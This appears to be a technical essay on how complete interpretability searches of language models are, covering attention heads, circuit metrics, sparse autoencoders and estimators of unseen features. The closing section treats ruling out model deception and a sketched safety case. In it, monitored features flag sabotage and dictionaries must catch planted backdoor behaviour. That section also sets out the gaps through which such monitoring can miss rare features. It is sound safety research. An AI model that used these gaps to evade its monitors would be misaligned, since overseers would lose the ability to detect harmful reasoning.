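1. They worked out which tokens the model already favoured when its activations reached the head. They kept the contributions from the 5 per cent of attended tokens that the model favoured most and replaced the others with averages.
2. From each remaining contribution, they kept only the part that directly lowers the logit of the attended token.

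They then compared the model's predictions with the original ones, using KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. If $D_{\text{kept}}$ is the average divergence when only copy suppression remains, and $D_{\text{ablated}}$ the divergence when the head's whole direct contribution to the output is replaced by its average, the share explained is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{ablated}}}$$

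The figure was 76.9 per cent on a broad sample of web text, and 88.1 per cent in the 1 per cent of cases where removing the head changed the predictions most. Few other accounts of a single head have been tested on such a broad range of text.

The team ran the same test on the other heads in the last three layers, and many of them also scored over 50 per cent. Head 10.7 scored highest, at 76.9 per cent, but almost any head would evidently get a good part of that score. The test also uses the head's attention weights from the model, so it doesn't check whether the team can predict how strongly the head will attend.

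In a harsher test, the team recalculated the attention using only how strongly the model was already predicting each token. This explained 25 per cent. The figure rose to 61 per cent after they allowed for related words, such as "prison" and "prisons", and fitted two adjustments for every token in the vocabulary.

| Test of head 10.7 | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Copy suppression only, by KL divergence | 76.9% |
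| Copy suppression only, by net change in loss | 82% |
| Copy suppression only, by absolute change in loss | 45% |
| Attention recalculated from predicted tokens, by KL divergence | 25% |
| The same, with related words and fitted adjustments | 61% |

These figures all describe the same head and nearly the same explanation. "Three-quarters explained" fairly summarises the first test, but it doesn't mean that only a quarter of the head's behaviour is still unknown.

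### Can a circuit score well and still be incomplete?

The same problem affects groups of heads. The indirect-object circuit preserves 87 per cent of GPT-2 Small's preference for the right name, but Wang and colleagues did not treat this as proof that the circuit was complete. They gave the example of a model with two identical circuits, either of which can do the task alone. A researcher who finds only one of them gets a perfect score but misses the other. The completeness test catches this by removing the known circuit from both the full model and the researcher's version of it. The full model can still do the task with its second circuit, while the researcher's version has nothing left.

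They also built a simpler circuit that left out the backup and negative name movers. It matched the full model's logit difference more closely than the full circuit did, with a gap of about 0.1 compared with 0.46. This is probably because the negative heads lower the logit difference, so leaving them out would offset the loss of other heads that raise it. Removing whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but a targeted search for the worst case found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

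The 87 per cent also depends on the MLP layers, all of which the team left intact. When they removed every MLP layer after the first, the model could not do the task.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) returned to this task and sorted the connections by how their effects combine. In an OR connection, either input is enough, as with the two identical circuits. These connections usually joined components in nearby layers. If that holds for other tasks, researchers could start looking for a hidden substitute near the component they already know.

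#### Small changes to the test

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two had ablated components in the same way. They then re-tested the indirect-object circuit, changing one methodological choice at a time.

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
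| Ablate connections between components instead of whole components | Much higher |
| Replace outputs with those from another prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position instead of selected ones | Lower |
| Use more prompts to calculate the average | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions. When Miller and colleagues tested it in that form, the median score was well over 100 per cent, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

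An invented case with two prompts shows why the last row of the table matters. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 5 on the first prompt and 1 on the second, while the circuit's is 3 on both. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 6/6, or 100 per cent, even though the circuit matches the model on neither prompt. Averaging the two percentages, 60 and 300, gives 180 per cent. Miller and colleagues found a similar spread in the real circuit, with scores of tens of thousands of per cent on a few prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst case along with the average.

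They argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Replacing activations with their average over sentences that all call for a name tests how the model picks the right name, while replacing them with zeros also tests how it comes to produce a name at all.

Miller and colleagues' clearest evidence comes from tiny transformers that are compiled from a known program instead of trained. One of these calculates what proportion of the characters so far are x's, and it has a connection that carries only the position of each token. Setting this connection to zero breaks the program, but replacing its value with the one from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both prompts. Earlier researchers had counted the connection as part of the true circuit and concluded that three automatic search methods missed parts of that circuit. Miller and colleagues used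 the same kind of ablation to define the true circuit and to search for it, and had every method search for connections. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly. So even when the true circuit is known, a search can look incomplete because it used a different ablation from the one that defined the circuit.

A 2026 result on whole capabilities points to gaps that are harder to attribute to the test. In preliminary experiments, Bair and colleagues reversed their usual test, keeping the heads they had identified for a task and removing most of the others. The models performed quite poorly, so the identified heads are necessary for the task but far from sufficient. However, they removed heads by setting their outputs to zero, and doing this to most of a model's heads at once would probably cause damage unrelated to the task. Replacing each head's output with its average would have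 been a fairer test.

### When other components compensate

An ablation can also understate how much a component matters, because other parts of the model may compensate, as the backup name movers do. Researchers call this self-repair. Wang and colleagues guessed that it resulted from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated even in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

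Self-repair doesn't require a spare copy of the missing component. *Copy Suppression* measured each later head's contribution to the logit difference before the removal of the name movers ($x_c$) and after it ($y_c$). Head $c$'s share of the repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

The two negative heads accounted for 39 per cent. They normally lower the logit of the correct name, which the name movers promote. Once the name movers are removed, there is less to counteract, so the negative heads lower it by less. The backup heads attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied, so removing the name movers makes the backup heads attend to it more and copy it themselves.

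*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested for self-repair outside this task, in every head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. For each head, it compared the direct contribution lost through ablation with the change in the output. If a head contributes 1.0 to the correct token's logit and the logit falls by only 0.3 without it, other components have repaired 0.7. To avoid measuring noise, the study averaged over the 2 per cent of tokens on which each head had the largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but ablating them usually still had a small effect on the output.

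Self-repair can make an attention layer seem better explained than it is. If a dictionary lacks a behaviour that a later layer can replace, inserting the reconstruction will barely change the loss. One way to avoid this is to change only what a component sends directly to the model's output, so that later components can't compensate. The main test of head 10.7 did this, and most of that head's effect on loss is direct. A direct measurement would miss most of what heads in early layers do, because they act mainly through later layers.

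### What do sparse autoencoders leave out?

If the remainder consists of features that an SAE has not learned yet, a larger dictionary should gradually capture it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested this in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* on two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, but they studied the residual stream, not the outputs of attention layers.

They tried to predict the SAE's error from the activations it was trying to reconstruct, using only a linear map $B$. This splits the error into two parts:

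$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear}} + \underbrace{(x - \hat{x} - Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear}}$$

About half of the error was linear, though the share ranged from 15 to 72 per cent between dictionaries. The linear part shrank as dictionaries grew, as one would expect if it contained the missing features. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size when the number of active features was fixed. If that trend continues, a larger dictionary with equally few active features would never explain everything.

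The team also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the linear part, and its features scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. These differences support the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer missing features, but they are too small to show that it contains none. Both parts of the error raised the model's loss, each roughly in proportion to its size.

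A better method for choosing which features should be active cut the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Reconstructions from the preceding layer's attention and MLP outputs helped a little more, but most of the error remained.

Large and small SAEs fail on the same tokens, which may be the most useful finding for a search that aims at completeness. Engels and colleagues predicted much of a large SAE's error at each token by multiplying a smaller SAE's error by a constant. Researchers could therefore save compute by using a small SAE to find the texts that a much larger one will reconstruct poorly.

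A 2025 result suggests that something similar happens in attention layers. He and colleagues compared the errors of their substitute layer with those of an SAE trained on the same attention layer. The two methods learn different kinds of units, but their errors were correlated. The errors tended to be large in the same layers and on the same tokens, and they pointed in similar directions. Two methods that find the same features may therefore also miss the same features, and any estimate based on the overlap between two searches has to allow for this.

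### Averages can hide opposite effects

A component with a small average effect may do very little, or it may have large effects that mostly cancel out. In GPT-2 Small, head 10.7 worsens the model's predictions on almost as many tokens as it improves them. Most heads in the last three layers directly worsen predictions on more than a quarter of tokens. Heads 8.10 and 9.5 worsen them on most tokens, although their average effect is helpful.

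This is why *Copy Suppression* reports both 82 and 45 per cent for changes in loss. Let $\Delta_t$ be the change in loss at token $t$ when only copy suppression remains, and $\Delta^0_t$ the change when the head's direct contribution is ablated. The two scores are

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_t]}{\mathbb{E}[\Delta^0_t]} = 82\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lvert\Delta_t\rvert}{\mathbb{E}\,\lvert\Delta^0_t\rvert} = 45\%$$

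In the first measure, an error that raises the loss on one token can cancel an error that lowers it on another, whereas the second measure counts both errors. The second measure reached 73.3 per cent on the tokens where the head changed the loss most, so the explanation does worst where the head has little effect.

Averages can also make a narrow effect look general. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a feature from an attention-output SAE whose activations showed that it was involved only in sentences where the repeated name came first, although it had seemed important for the indirect-object task as a whole. The post recommends reporting how much an effect varies along with its average. It also warns against testing one subgroup after another until one stands out, since a few will look special by chance. A researcher who finds a pattern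 this way should check it on new texts.

### Ranking texts by what remains

The most direct way to use the remainder in a search is to find the texts where it matters most and read them. For an attention layer, the procedure would be:

1. Subtract the reconstruction from the layer's output, which leaves the remainder $x - \hat{x}$.
2. Run the model on a broad sample of text, once intact and once without the remainder.
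3. At each token, measure the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, which counts harmful and helpful changes alike.
4. Rank the tokens by this number and read the worst cases first, together with the surrounding text.
5. Describe any pattern, add it to the explanation and repeat on new text.

In the invented example, missing a behaviour that affected one token in a thousand lowered the loss-recovered score by only 0.4 points. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, the behaviour would occur about 100 times. Missing it would raise the loss by 2 nats each time, while the reconstruction's other errors would raise it by 0.1 nats on average. Most of those 100 tokens should therefore appear near the top of the list.

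McDougall and colleagues carried out most of this procedure for a single head. They ranked tokens by the effect of the whole head. The 5 per cent of tokens on which the head helped most accounted for half of its total benefit. In a sample of these tokens, 80 per cent met their criteria for copy suppression.

They then examined the failures in their harsher test. The worst often involved proper nouns and related words, which led to the changes that raised the score from 25 to 61 per cent. Among 6,000 predictions, they then found 57 where the improved version still differed substantially from the model. In 39 of these, the head was attending most to a capitalised word. The team concluded that the head was probably still doing copy suppression that their formula had failed to capture, rather than something entirely different. That is plausible, but they had proposed copy suppression themselves,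 and the other 18 cases did not fit the pattern. They also acknowledge that the head has other important functions.

Others have done parts of this or suggested it. Engels et al. trained new dictionaries on the remainder and compared errors token by token, but in the residual stream. Miller et al. recommend, for circuits, looking at the worst cases. Wang et al. searched for the sets of heads that their circuit explained worst, but left interpreting them to future work. He et al. propose studying the errors their method shares with SAEs to discover new behaviour in attention layers.

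The procedure would be harder to apply to a whole layer than to head 10.7. The remainder would mix many behaviours, and some of it might not consist of features at all, judging by the nonlinear error in the residual stream. Self-repair would also push some tokens down the list, though a second ranking by the remainder's direct effect on the output would recover some of them. The amount of reading seems manageable, though, since the 57 failures that McDougall and colleagues inspected were less than 1 per cent of their sample.

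## How can one test for kinds of feature that nobody has named?

Ranking texts by the unexplained remainder shows where an account of an attention layer fails, but not how many kinds of feature it lacks. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate the number of species in a forest from the ones they have caught. Several of their methods also work for features, and don't require knowing what the missing kinds look like. But these methods assume that the researcher knows how each feature entered the sample, and researchers searching attention layers rarely do.

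### Drawing features at random

Suppose a family makes up a share $p$ of the features in a dictionary. If a researcher draws $n$ features at random, the chance that none of them belongs to the family is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a family makes up 2 per cent of the features, a random sample of 30 will miss it with probability $0.98^{30} \approx 0.55$. For a family that makes up 10 per cent, the probability is 0.04. The samples of 30 features per layer in GPT-2 Small were therefore large enough to catch the biggest families but not the small ones.

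A sample can also miss many families when each one is small. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the expected number of unseen families as $K(1-1/K)^n$, for a sample of size $n$ and $K$ equally common families. With 50 families of 2 per cent each, a sample of 30 would miss about 27 on average. The researcher would find about 23 varied families and have no obvious reason to think that most were missing.

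The same formula gives a limit on how common a missed family could be. If a family does not appear in $n$ random draws, one can be 95 per cent confident that its share is below roughly $3/n$, which approximates the value of $p$ for which $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. The limit is about 10 per cent for 30 draws, 1 per cent for 300 and 0.1 per cent for 3,000.

These calculations assume that the researcher always recognises a member of the family. If that happens only 30 per cent of the time, as for the unfamiliar features in the earlier example, the chance of missing a family that makes up 10 per cent of the features in 30 draws rises from 0.04 to $0.97^{30} \approx 0.40$. The limit becomes $3/(0.3\,n)$, so after 100 draws it is 10 per cent instead of 3 per cent.

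Inspecting top-ranked features doesn't give any such limit, because a ranking can exclude a whole family of features, however large. The ranking used in the survey of GPT-2 Small made features spread over several heads less likely to be selected, and inspecting more features chosen the same way might not have helped.

Researchers can oversample some features as long as they know by how much. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, drew 150 features in three equal groups according to how often they were active. An attention study could do the same to ensure that rare features appear, then weight each group by its true size. The Boltz-1 sample covered only the 20th to 60th percentiles of frequency, so its results don't apply to the rarest or the most common features.

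### Comparing two searches

Random sampling can reveal only what is in the dictionary. A comparison between two separate searches can give some idea of what neither has found. Biologists catch and tag some animals, release them, and later check how many of a second catch have tags. If the catches contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ animals and $n_{12}$ appear in both, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the whole population is

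$$\hat N = \frac{n_1\, n_2}{n_{12}}$$

Suppose one team finds 60 feature families, another finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The first team found 30 of the second team's 50, or 60 per cent. If it also found 60 per cent of all families, the total is 100. Together the teams found 80, so 20 are missing. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that people have used such methods to estimate the number of faults in a large codebase and the number of academic articles on a topic. Looking for features is more like these tasks than like trapping animals.

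The estimate requires the two searches to be independent, meaning that a family on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Researchers who have read the same papers will not search independently. In an invented example, a layer has 200 families, and each team finds a familiar family with probability 0.9 and any other with probability 0.1.

| | Families | Found by each team | Found by both | Found by neither |
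|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 50 | 45 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| Other | 150 | 15 | 1.5 | 121.5 |
| Total | 200 | 60 | 42 | 122 |

The estimate is $60 \times 60 / 42$, or about 86. The teams have seen 78 families, so they would conclude that about 8 remain, when in fact 122 do. They didn't copy from each other. Their estimate is too low only because the same families are easy for both. If $p$ is the chance that a team finds a given family, and it is the same for both teams, the estimate comes out near

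$$\hat N \approx N\,\frac{(\text{mean of } p)^2}{\text{mean of } p^2}$$

The fraction is 1 if every family is equally easy to find and less than 1 otherwise.

Other problems push the estimate up. If each method tends to miss what the other finds, the two will share few findings even when little is left to find. The teams may also describe the same family in different words. If they overlook 10 of the 30 matches in the first example for this reason, the estimate rises from 100 to 150, so they should agree on a rule for matching descriptions before they compare lists. The estimate is most useful as a rough minimum, when the teams share expectations and have matched their lists carefully.

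### Counting what turned up only once

The Good–Turing estimate needs just one random sample. It uses the kinds that appeared exactly once, on the reasoning that a sample with many of these has probably missed many others. If $T_n$ kinds appeared once in $n$ draws, the probability that the next draw is of a new kind is about

$$\frac{T_n}{n}$$

*Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) proves that this is accurate for large samples, with an error bound that depends only on $n$. It works even if the number of kinds is infinite, which helps when nobody knows whether feature families have natural boundaries.

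Suppose a researcher draws 200 features at random and sorts them into families, and 24 of the families have exactly one member in the sample. About 12 per cent of the layer's features then belong to unseen families. The $3/n$ limit concerns one family at a time, so after 200 draws any particular unseen family probably has less than 1.5 per cent of the features, but all the unseen families together may still have 12 per cent.

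The estimate depends on how finely the researcher sorts features into families. Someone who separates induction on surnames from induction on place names will have more families with one member, and so a higher estimate, than someone who groups them. The estimate also depends on the features that the researcher doesn't understand. If 30 of the 200 are unclear and each is the only one of its kind, the estimate rises from 12 to 27 per cent. Leaving them out of the report would hide this uncertainty.

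A researcher can also sample texts instead of features. The ordinary Good-Turing estimate does not allow for a head showing several behaviours in one passage, but Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* that an estimate of the same form still works. If someone reads 500 random passages and 40 of a head's behaviours each appear in only one of them, the next passage should contain 40/500 = 0.08 new behaviours on average. The researcher could use this estimate to decide when to stop reading.

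Nobody seems to have published a Lincoln–Petersen or Good–Turing estimate for the features of a neural network, in attention layers or elsewhere. The closest work trains the same kind of dictionary many times and counts how often each feature reappears.

### Training the same dictionary again

An SAE starts training from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to different features. Researchers have tested this in MLP layers and the residual stream but apparently not in attention layers, so the numbers below are only a guide to what an attention study might find.

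Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random initialization. They matched features between the two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of the features were shared, and only 30 per cent were shared for a larger dictionary on Llama 3 8B.

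Features without a partner in the other dictionary were harder to interpret on average, but some were clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a researcher with only the other dictionary would not have found it.

The Lincoln–Petersen formula turns the 42 per cent into a total of about 78,000 features, which is too low because the formula assumes that every feature is equally likely to appear in a run. Paulo and Belrose later trained nine SAEs. If every feature had a 42 per cent chance of appearing in each run, only about 1 per cent of one dictionary's features ($0.58^8$) would be missing from all eight others. The actual share was about 35 per cent, so some features must appear in nearly every run and many others hardly ever.

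Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often features reappear across runs, using 96 SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of them, and a tenth in 5 per cent or fewer. The features that rarely reappeared were active less often and tended to respond to spelling, such as words that start with "Tro". Removing them harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable features, even when the team removed four times as many unstable ones.

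The individual directions of these unstable features changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space each time. The SAEs seem to have divided one region in different ways. The team reproduced the effect with 100 invented features, 20 of which lay in a shared two-dimensional plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a feature learned from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. A researcher who counts every unmatched direction as a new feature will therefore overestimate what a single dictionary has missed.

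Agreement also depends heavily on the settings. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs on Pythia-70M and found that 64 per cent of features appeared in all three when 64 features could be active at a time, 56 per cent with 128 and about 3 per cent with 256. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found that fewer than 4 per cent of features matched when two features had to be each other's closest match and have a similarity of at least 0.7. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found a close match for 94 per cent.

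| Study | Dictionaries trained on | Features that reappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, residual stream | 94% |
| Lim and colleagues, 64 active features | Pythia-70M, residual stream | 64% (in both other runs) |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP layer | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP layer | 30% |
| *How Pruning Reshapes Features* | Several models, including Gemma 3 and Llama | 1.1–3.9% |

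These studies differ in model, dictionary and matching rule at once, so the table can't show which matters most. It does show that an agreement figure means little by itself. A team that wants to find as many features as possible should train several dictionaries and pool them instead of choosing one. Gerasimov and colleagues did this, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the features that reappeared most. After brief training, it explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE. If the goal is completeness, the features that appeared only once are also worth keeping in a separate list.

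#### Do larger dictionaries find new kinds?

Leask and colleagues also compared dictionaries of different sizes, from 768 to 98,304 features. Their method, called stitching, moves a feature from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the smaller SAE's error falls, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the feature duplicates information the smaller SAE already represented.

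Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these was for the phrase "make sure". The nearest features in the smallest dictionary had a similarity to it of about 0.3, and that dictionary's reconstruction error was about a fifth higher on text where the "make sure" feature was active. Yet the smallest dictionary recovered 91.5 per cent of the loss, so a dictionary can score well and still miss hundreds of features.

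However, many features in larger dictionaries are combinations of features in smaller ones. A dictionary with six features can represent three colours and three shapes, using two active features for each coloured shape. A dictionary with nine can give each combination, such as "blue square", its own feature, so only one needs to be active. When the team trained a further SAE on the features of a large dictionary, it split "Einstein" into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. Larger dictionaries will therefore keep adding features even after they stop capturing new information. Stitching can distinguish features that add information from those that recombine existing ones, but it can't reveal what the largest dictionary lacks.

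### Checklists from outside the catalogue

Another test starts from a list of things the model demonstrably knows and looks for a feature for each one. The best-known example is from Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, reissued as Templeton (2026). The study trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the residual stream in the middle of the model. The model could name every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest dictionary. The model must represent the other boroughs somehow, perhaps through combinations of features, so the dictionary was incomplete as a list of single concepts.

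*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) introduced a general score, based on a similar idea, for how well single SAE features represent concepts that the researchers expected a model to have. Larger dictionaries generally scored better in GPT-2 Small.

Researchers can calculate what percentage of a checklist a dictionary covers because they know the total, but that percentage applies only to the list. A dictionary could have a feature for every London borough and still have none for sarcasm, and nobody would notice unless sarcasm was on a list too. If researchers draw up the checklist from known attention features, it will have the same gaps as the catalogue.

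Researchers would do better to use lists that other people wrote for other purposes. Voita and colleagues tested their translation models for four grammatical relations, whereas linguists' schemes for labeling sentences contain a few dozen. A programming language's specification lists every construct in which one token refers back to another. For each entry, a researcher could confirm that the model handles it correctly, then look for an attention feature that carries the information. If the model handles an entry but no feature explains it, the search has definitely missed something, and the researcher has examples to study.

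### Models whose features are known

Researchers can also test a method on data they built themselves, where they know every feature. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), each data point was the sum of three features from a set of 4,096, and the paper's own training algorithm recovered nearly the whole set. By contrast, the SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only about 9 per cent of the true features.

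The second result shows that a dictionary can reproduce much of the data even when most of its directions are wrong, and the reconstruction score would not show the error. The first result shows that a dictionary can succeed on simple data, but the features in that data were random and independent of one another, unlike features in language.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) tries to make the data more realistic. Its features can overlap, occur together and form hierarchies, as "dog" and "animal" do. The version that *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) used to check other SAE scores has 16,384 of them. The benchmark measures how closely learned directions match the true ones and also how many different features they match:

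$$\text{uniqueness} = \frac{\text{number of different true features that are a best match}}{\text{number of learned features}}$$

If 1,000 learned features have only 600 different best matches, uniqueness is 0.6. Without this second measure, a dictionary with many copies of a few easy features could look better than it is.

None of these tests involves attention. The closest is the toy model by Jermyn and colleagues, which has five artificial attention features and two heads. A harder version would contain dozens of feature families with different rules for where to attend, including some unlike any in the literature. One team would build the model and another would search it without knowing the rules. This would test the searchers as well as their method. If they identified 18 of 20 familiar families but only 6 of 20 strange ones, they could use those recognition rates, 90 and 30 per cent,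 to correct a count from a real model. The correction would be rough, because strange rules invented by people may be easier or harder to recognise than those that models learn.

### Predicting attention on new text

An explanation of a head can also reveal what is missing, if it is precise enough to be proved wrong. The researcher writes down when the head attends and to what, then tests this rule on text that wasn't used to form it. Suppose the head attends strongly to an earlier token in 1,000 places, and the rule predicts 700 places, 630 of them correctly. Its predictions are right 90 per cent of the time, but they cover only 63 per cent of the places where the head attends strongly. Any behaviour that nobody has named must be among the 370 places the rule missed.

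One can measure the first of these figures with sentences written to fit the rule, such as the 185 about cities and countries, but measuring the second requires ordinary text.

A rule's failures can matter more than its score. The obvious rule for the line-width head would be right 98.7 per cent of the time if one tested it once on each year from 1000 to 1999. But all 13 failures would be at the end of that range, which is clearly a pattern and not noise.

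Kissane and colleagues ran such a test on the feature that predicts "board" by induction. They wrote a simple rule for when the feature should be active and checked it on a million tokens. In 68 cases, the text met the rule but the feature was inactive. They read all 68 and found that "board" was not a sensible prediction in any of them, often because the text gave a stronger reason to repeat another token. So their rule had left out competition between possible repeats. They also found weak activations that the rule did not predict, which they attributed to mundane causes.

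Luger and colleagues suggest giving a head's description to a second model, which would check every example in a dataset and flag the ones that don't fit. This check needs a precise description, which they lacked for the answer-selection head. The second model should also have to predict which token the head attends to before it sees the answer, because otherwise it may accept almost any example.

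### A protocol for an attention study

No published study of an attention layer seems to combine these tests. A team could do so as follows:

1. Before looking at any features, write down the unit, the texts and the weight that coverage will refer to, along with a rule for when two descriptions count as the same family.
2. Train the dictionary at least three times from different random starts. Pool the features and record how many runs each one appeared in.
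3. Draw 300 active features at random from each layer, with 100 each from the rare, middling and common ones. Note how many features each group contains in total.
4. For each feature, collect its strongest examples, a random selection of other texts in which it is active, and similar texts in which it is not. Use at least two collections of text, and show which earlier tokens supplied the information.
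5. Hide the layer, the head and any scores for known behaviours. Mix in random directions and features from an untrained copy of the model.
6. Have two people label every feature separately, with the same time for each. They can choose a known family, describe a new one or answer "unclear".
7. Turn each description into predictions about new text, and sort the failures by what they have in common.
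8. Calculate the sampling limits and the Good–Turing estimate, once with every unclear feature counted as familiar and once with each counted as a new kind.
9. Ask a second team to search the same layer with a different method, then compare the lists.

Labelling would take each person 50 hours per layer at ten minutes per feature. If a family of features doesn't appear among the 100 from one group, it probably makes up less than 3 per cent of that group, provided the labellers would have recognised it.

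Some of the "unclear" features may belong to kinds that nobody has named, so they are worth testing further. The Boltz-1 study used a test that doesn't require naming the feature. A judge sees five passages, four in which the feature is active and one in which it is not, and has to pick out the intruder. Guessing succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and the study counted a feature as interpretable if the judge succeeded at least half the time. If judges can reliably spot the intruder for a feature that both labellers called unclear, the feature has a pattern that neither labeller could describe.

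The controls in step 5 are necessary because people and models find patterns too easily. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights could still get high scores for automatic explanations, but few of those features reappeared in other runs. An unclear feature that passes the intruder test is therefore a much better candidate if it also appears in every run.

The report should also list what the team did not examine. For an attention study, this would include features that were never active on the chosen texts, distances longer than the passages, languages and file types outside the sample, the rules for where heads attend if the dictionary covers only outputs, and the share of the layer's effect in the unexplained remainder. The report should mention abandoned designs too. The Boltz-1 paper discloses an earlier comparison, on a different sample, that found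 no link between how stable features were and how easy they were to interpret, because it had looked only at very common features, almost none of which were clear.

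## How complete does a search have to be?

How complete a search has to be depends on what the researcher wants to claim. One good example is enough to show that a model has a certain feature, but showing that it has no feature of some kind also requires accounting for the features nobody has found. Researchers disagree about whether showing absence is a realistic goal, and so about how much coverage to aim for.

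### The argument from enumeration

The main argument for completeness comes from Anthropic's *Interpretability Dreams*, where Olah (2023) wrote that safety calls for claims like "a model will never lie". Machine learning tests usually measure average performance on a set of examples, but this claim covers every input, including inputs unlike any in the tests, and nobody can try them all. Olah hoped that a complete list of features would offer another way to cover everything a model does, though he called the idea vague and highly speculative.

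Elhage and colleagues had sketched the argument a year earlier in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Applied to deception, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. If a model can deliberately deceive people, some of its features take part in the deception.
2. Researchers have a list of all the model's features.
3. For each feature on the list, they can tell whether it takes part in deception.
4. None of them does.
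5. Therefore, the model cannot deliberately deceive people.

Incomplete coverage breaks the second premise. Let $U$ be all the model's features, $F$ the ones researchers have found, and $D(u)$ the statement that feature $u$ takes part in deception. The researchers have checked the statement on the left and want to conclude the one on the right:

$$\forall u \in F:\ \neg D(u) \qquad\qquad \forall u \in U:\ \neg D(u)$$

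The conclusion follows only if no feature outside $F$ takes part. But if researchers find a feature in $F$ that does take part, that finding holds no matter how many other features are missing.

A complete list of features may not be possible. Elhage and colleagues say they often imagine infinitely many features, with importance that shrinks towards zero. If so, researchers would have to stop at some level of importance, which could leave out a feature that matters only in rare situations.

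The fourth premise is also too strong. A model that can follow the plot of a spy novel has to represent deception, so a search should find features for it. Elhage and colleagues concede this in a footnote and suggest the narrower claim that the deception features take no part in certain circuits. Attention features matter more for this narrower claim because they move information between tokens. Researchers could find every deception feature in the residual stream and still not know whether an unidentified attention feature carries one of them to the place where the model writes its answer.

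### How much is a clean search worth?

One reply is that the list doesn't have to contain everything, as long as it would contain any dangerous feature. Suppose researchers initially think there is a probability $p$ that the model has such a feature, and their search would find it with probability $c$ if it existed. If the search never raises a false alarm and finds nothing, the probability that the feature exists falls to

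$$\frac{p\,(1-c)}{1-pc}$$

If $p$ is 10 per cent, the results are as follows:

| Chance that the search would find the feature ($c$) | Probability that it exists after a clean search |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

A clean search always gives some reassurance, but only a little unless $c$ is high. The usual coverage figures don't measure $c$, because a dictionary can score well on them and still lack rare features. Even if the dictionary contains the feature, someone would still have to recognise it for what it is.

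In November 2024, Anthropic published a sketch of a safety case based on this weaker requirement. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. In the sketch, hypothetical developers train dictionaries on every layer, flag features related to sabotage and monitor them while the model is in use. They don't need to explain every feature, but at least one flagged feature has to become active whenever the model reasons in a seriously harmful way.

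The sketch includes a plan for making sure that the dictionaries contain rare features. Let $b$ be the number of training examples it takes to plant a hidden harmful behaviour in the model, and $r$ the number a dictionary needs to learn the feature involved. A dictionary trained on a share $q$ of the model's training data will see about $qb$ of the planted examples, so it needs

$$q \ge \frac{r}{b}$$

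If planting the behaviour takes 1,000 examples and the dictionary needs 200 to catch it, a fifth of the training data is enough. If the dictionary needs 2,000, even the full training data is not enough. The plan assumes that accidental harmful behaviours need more examples than planted ones, so a dictionary that catches the planted ones should catch the accidental ones too.

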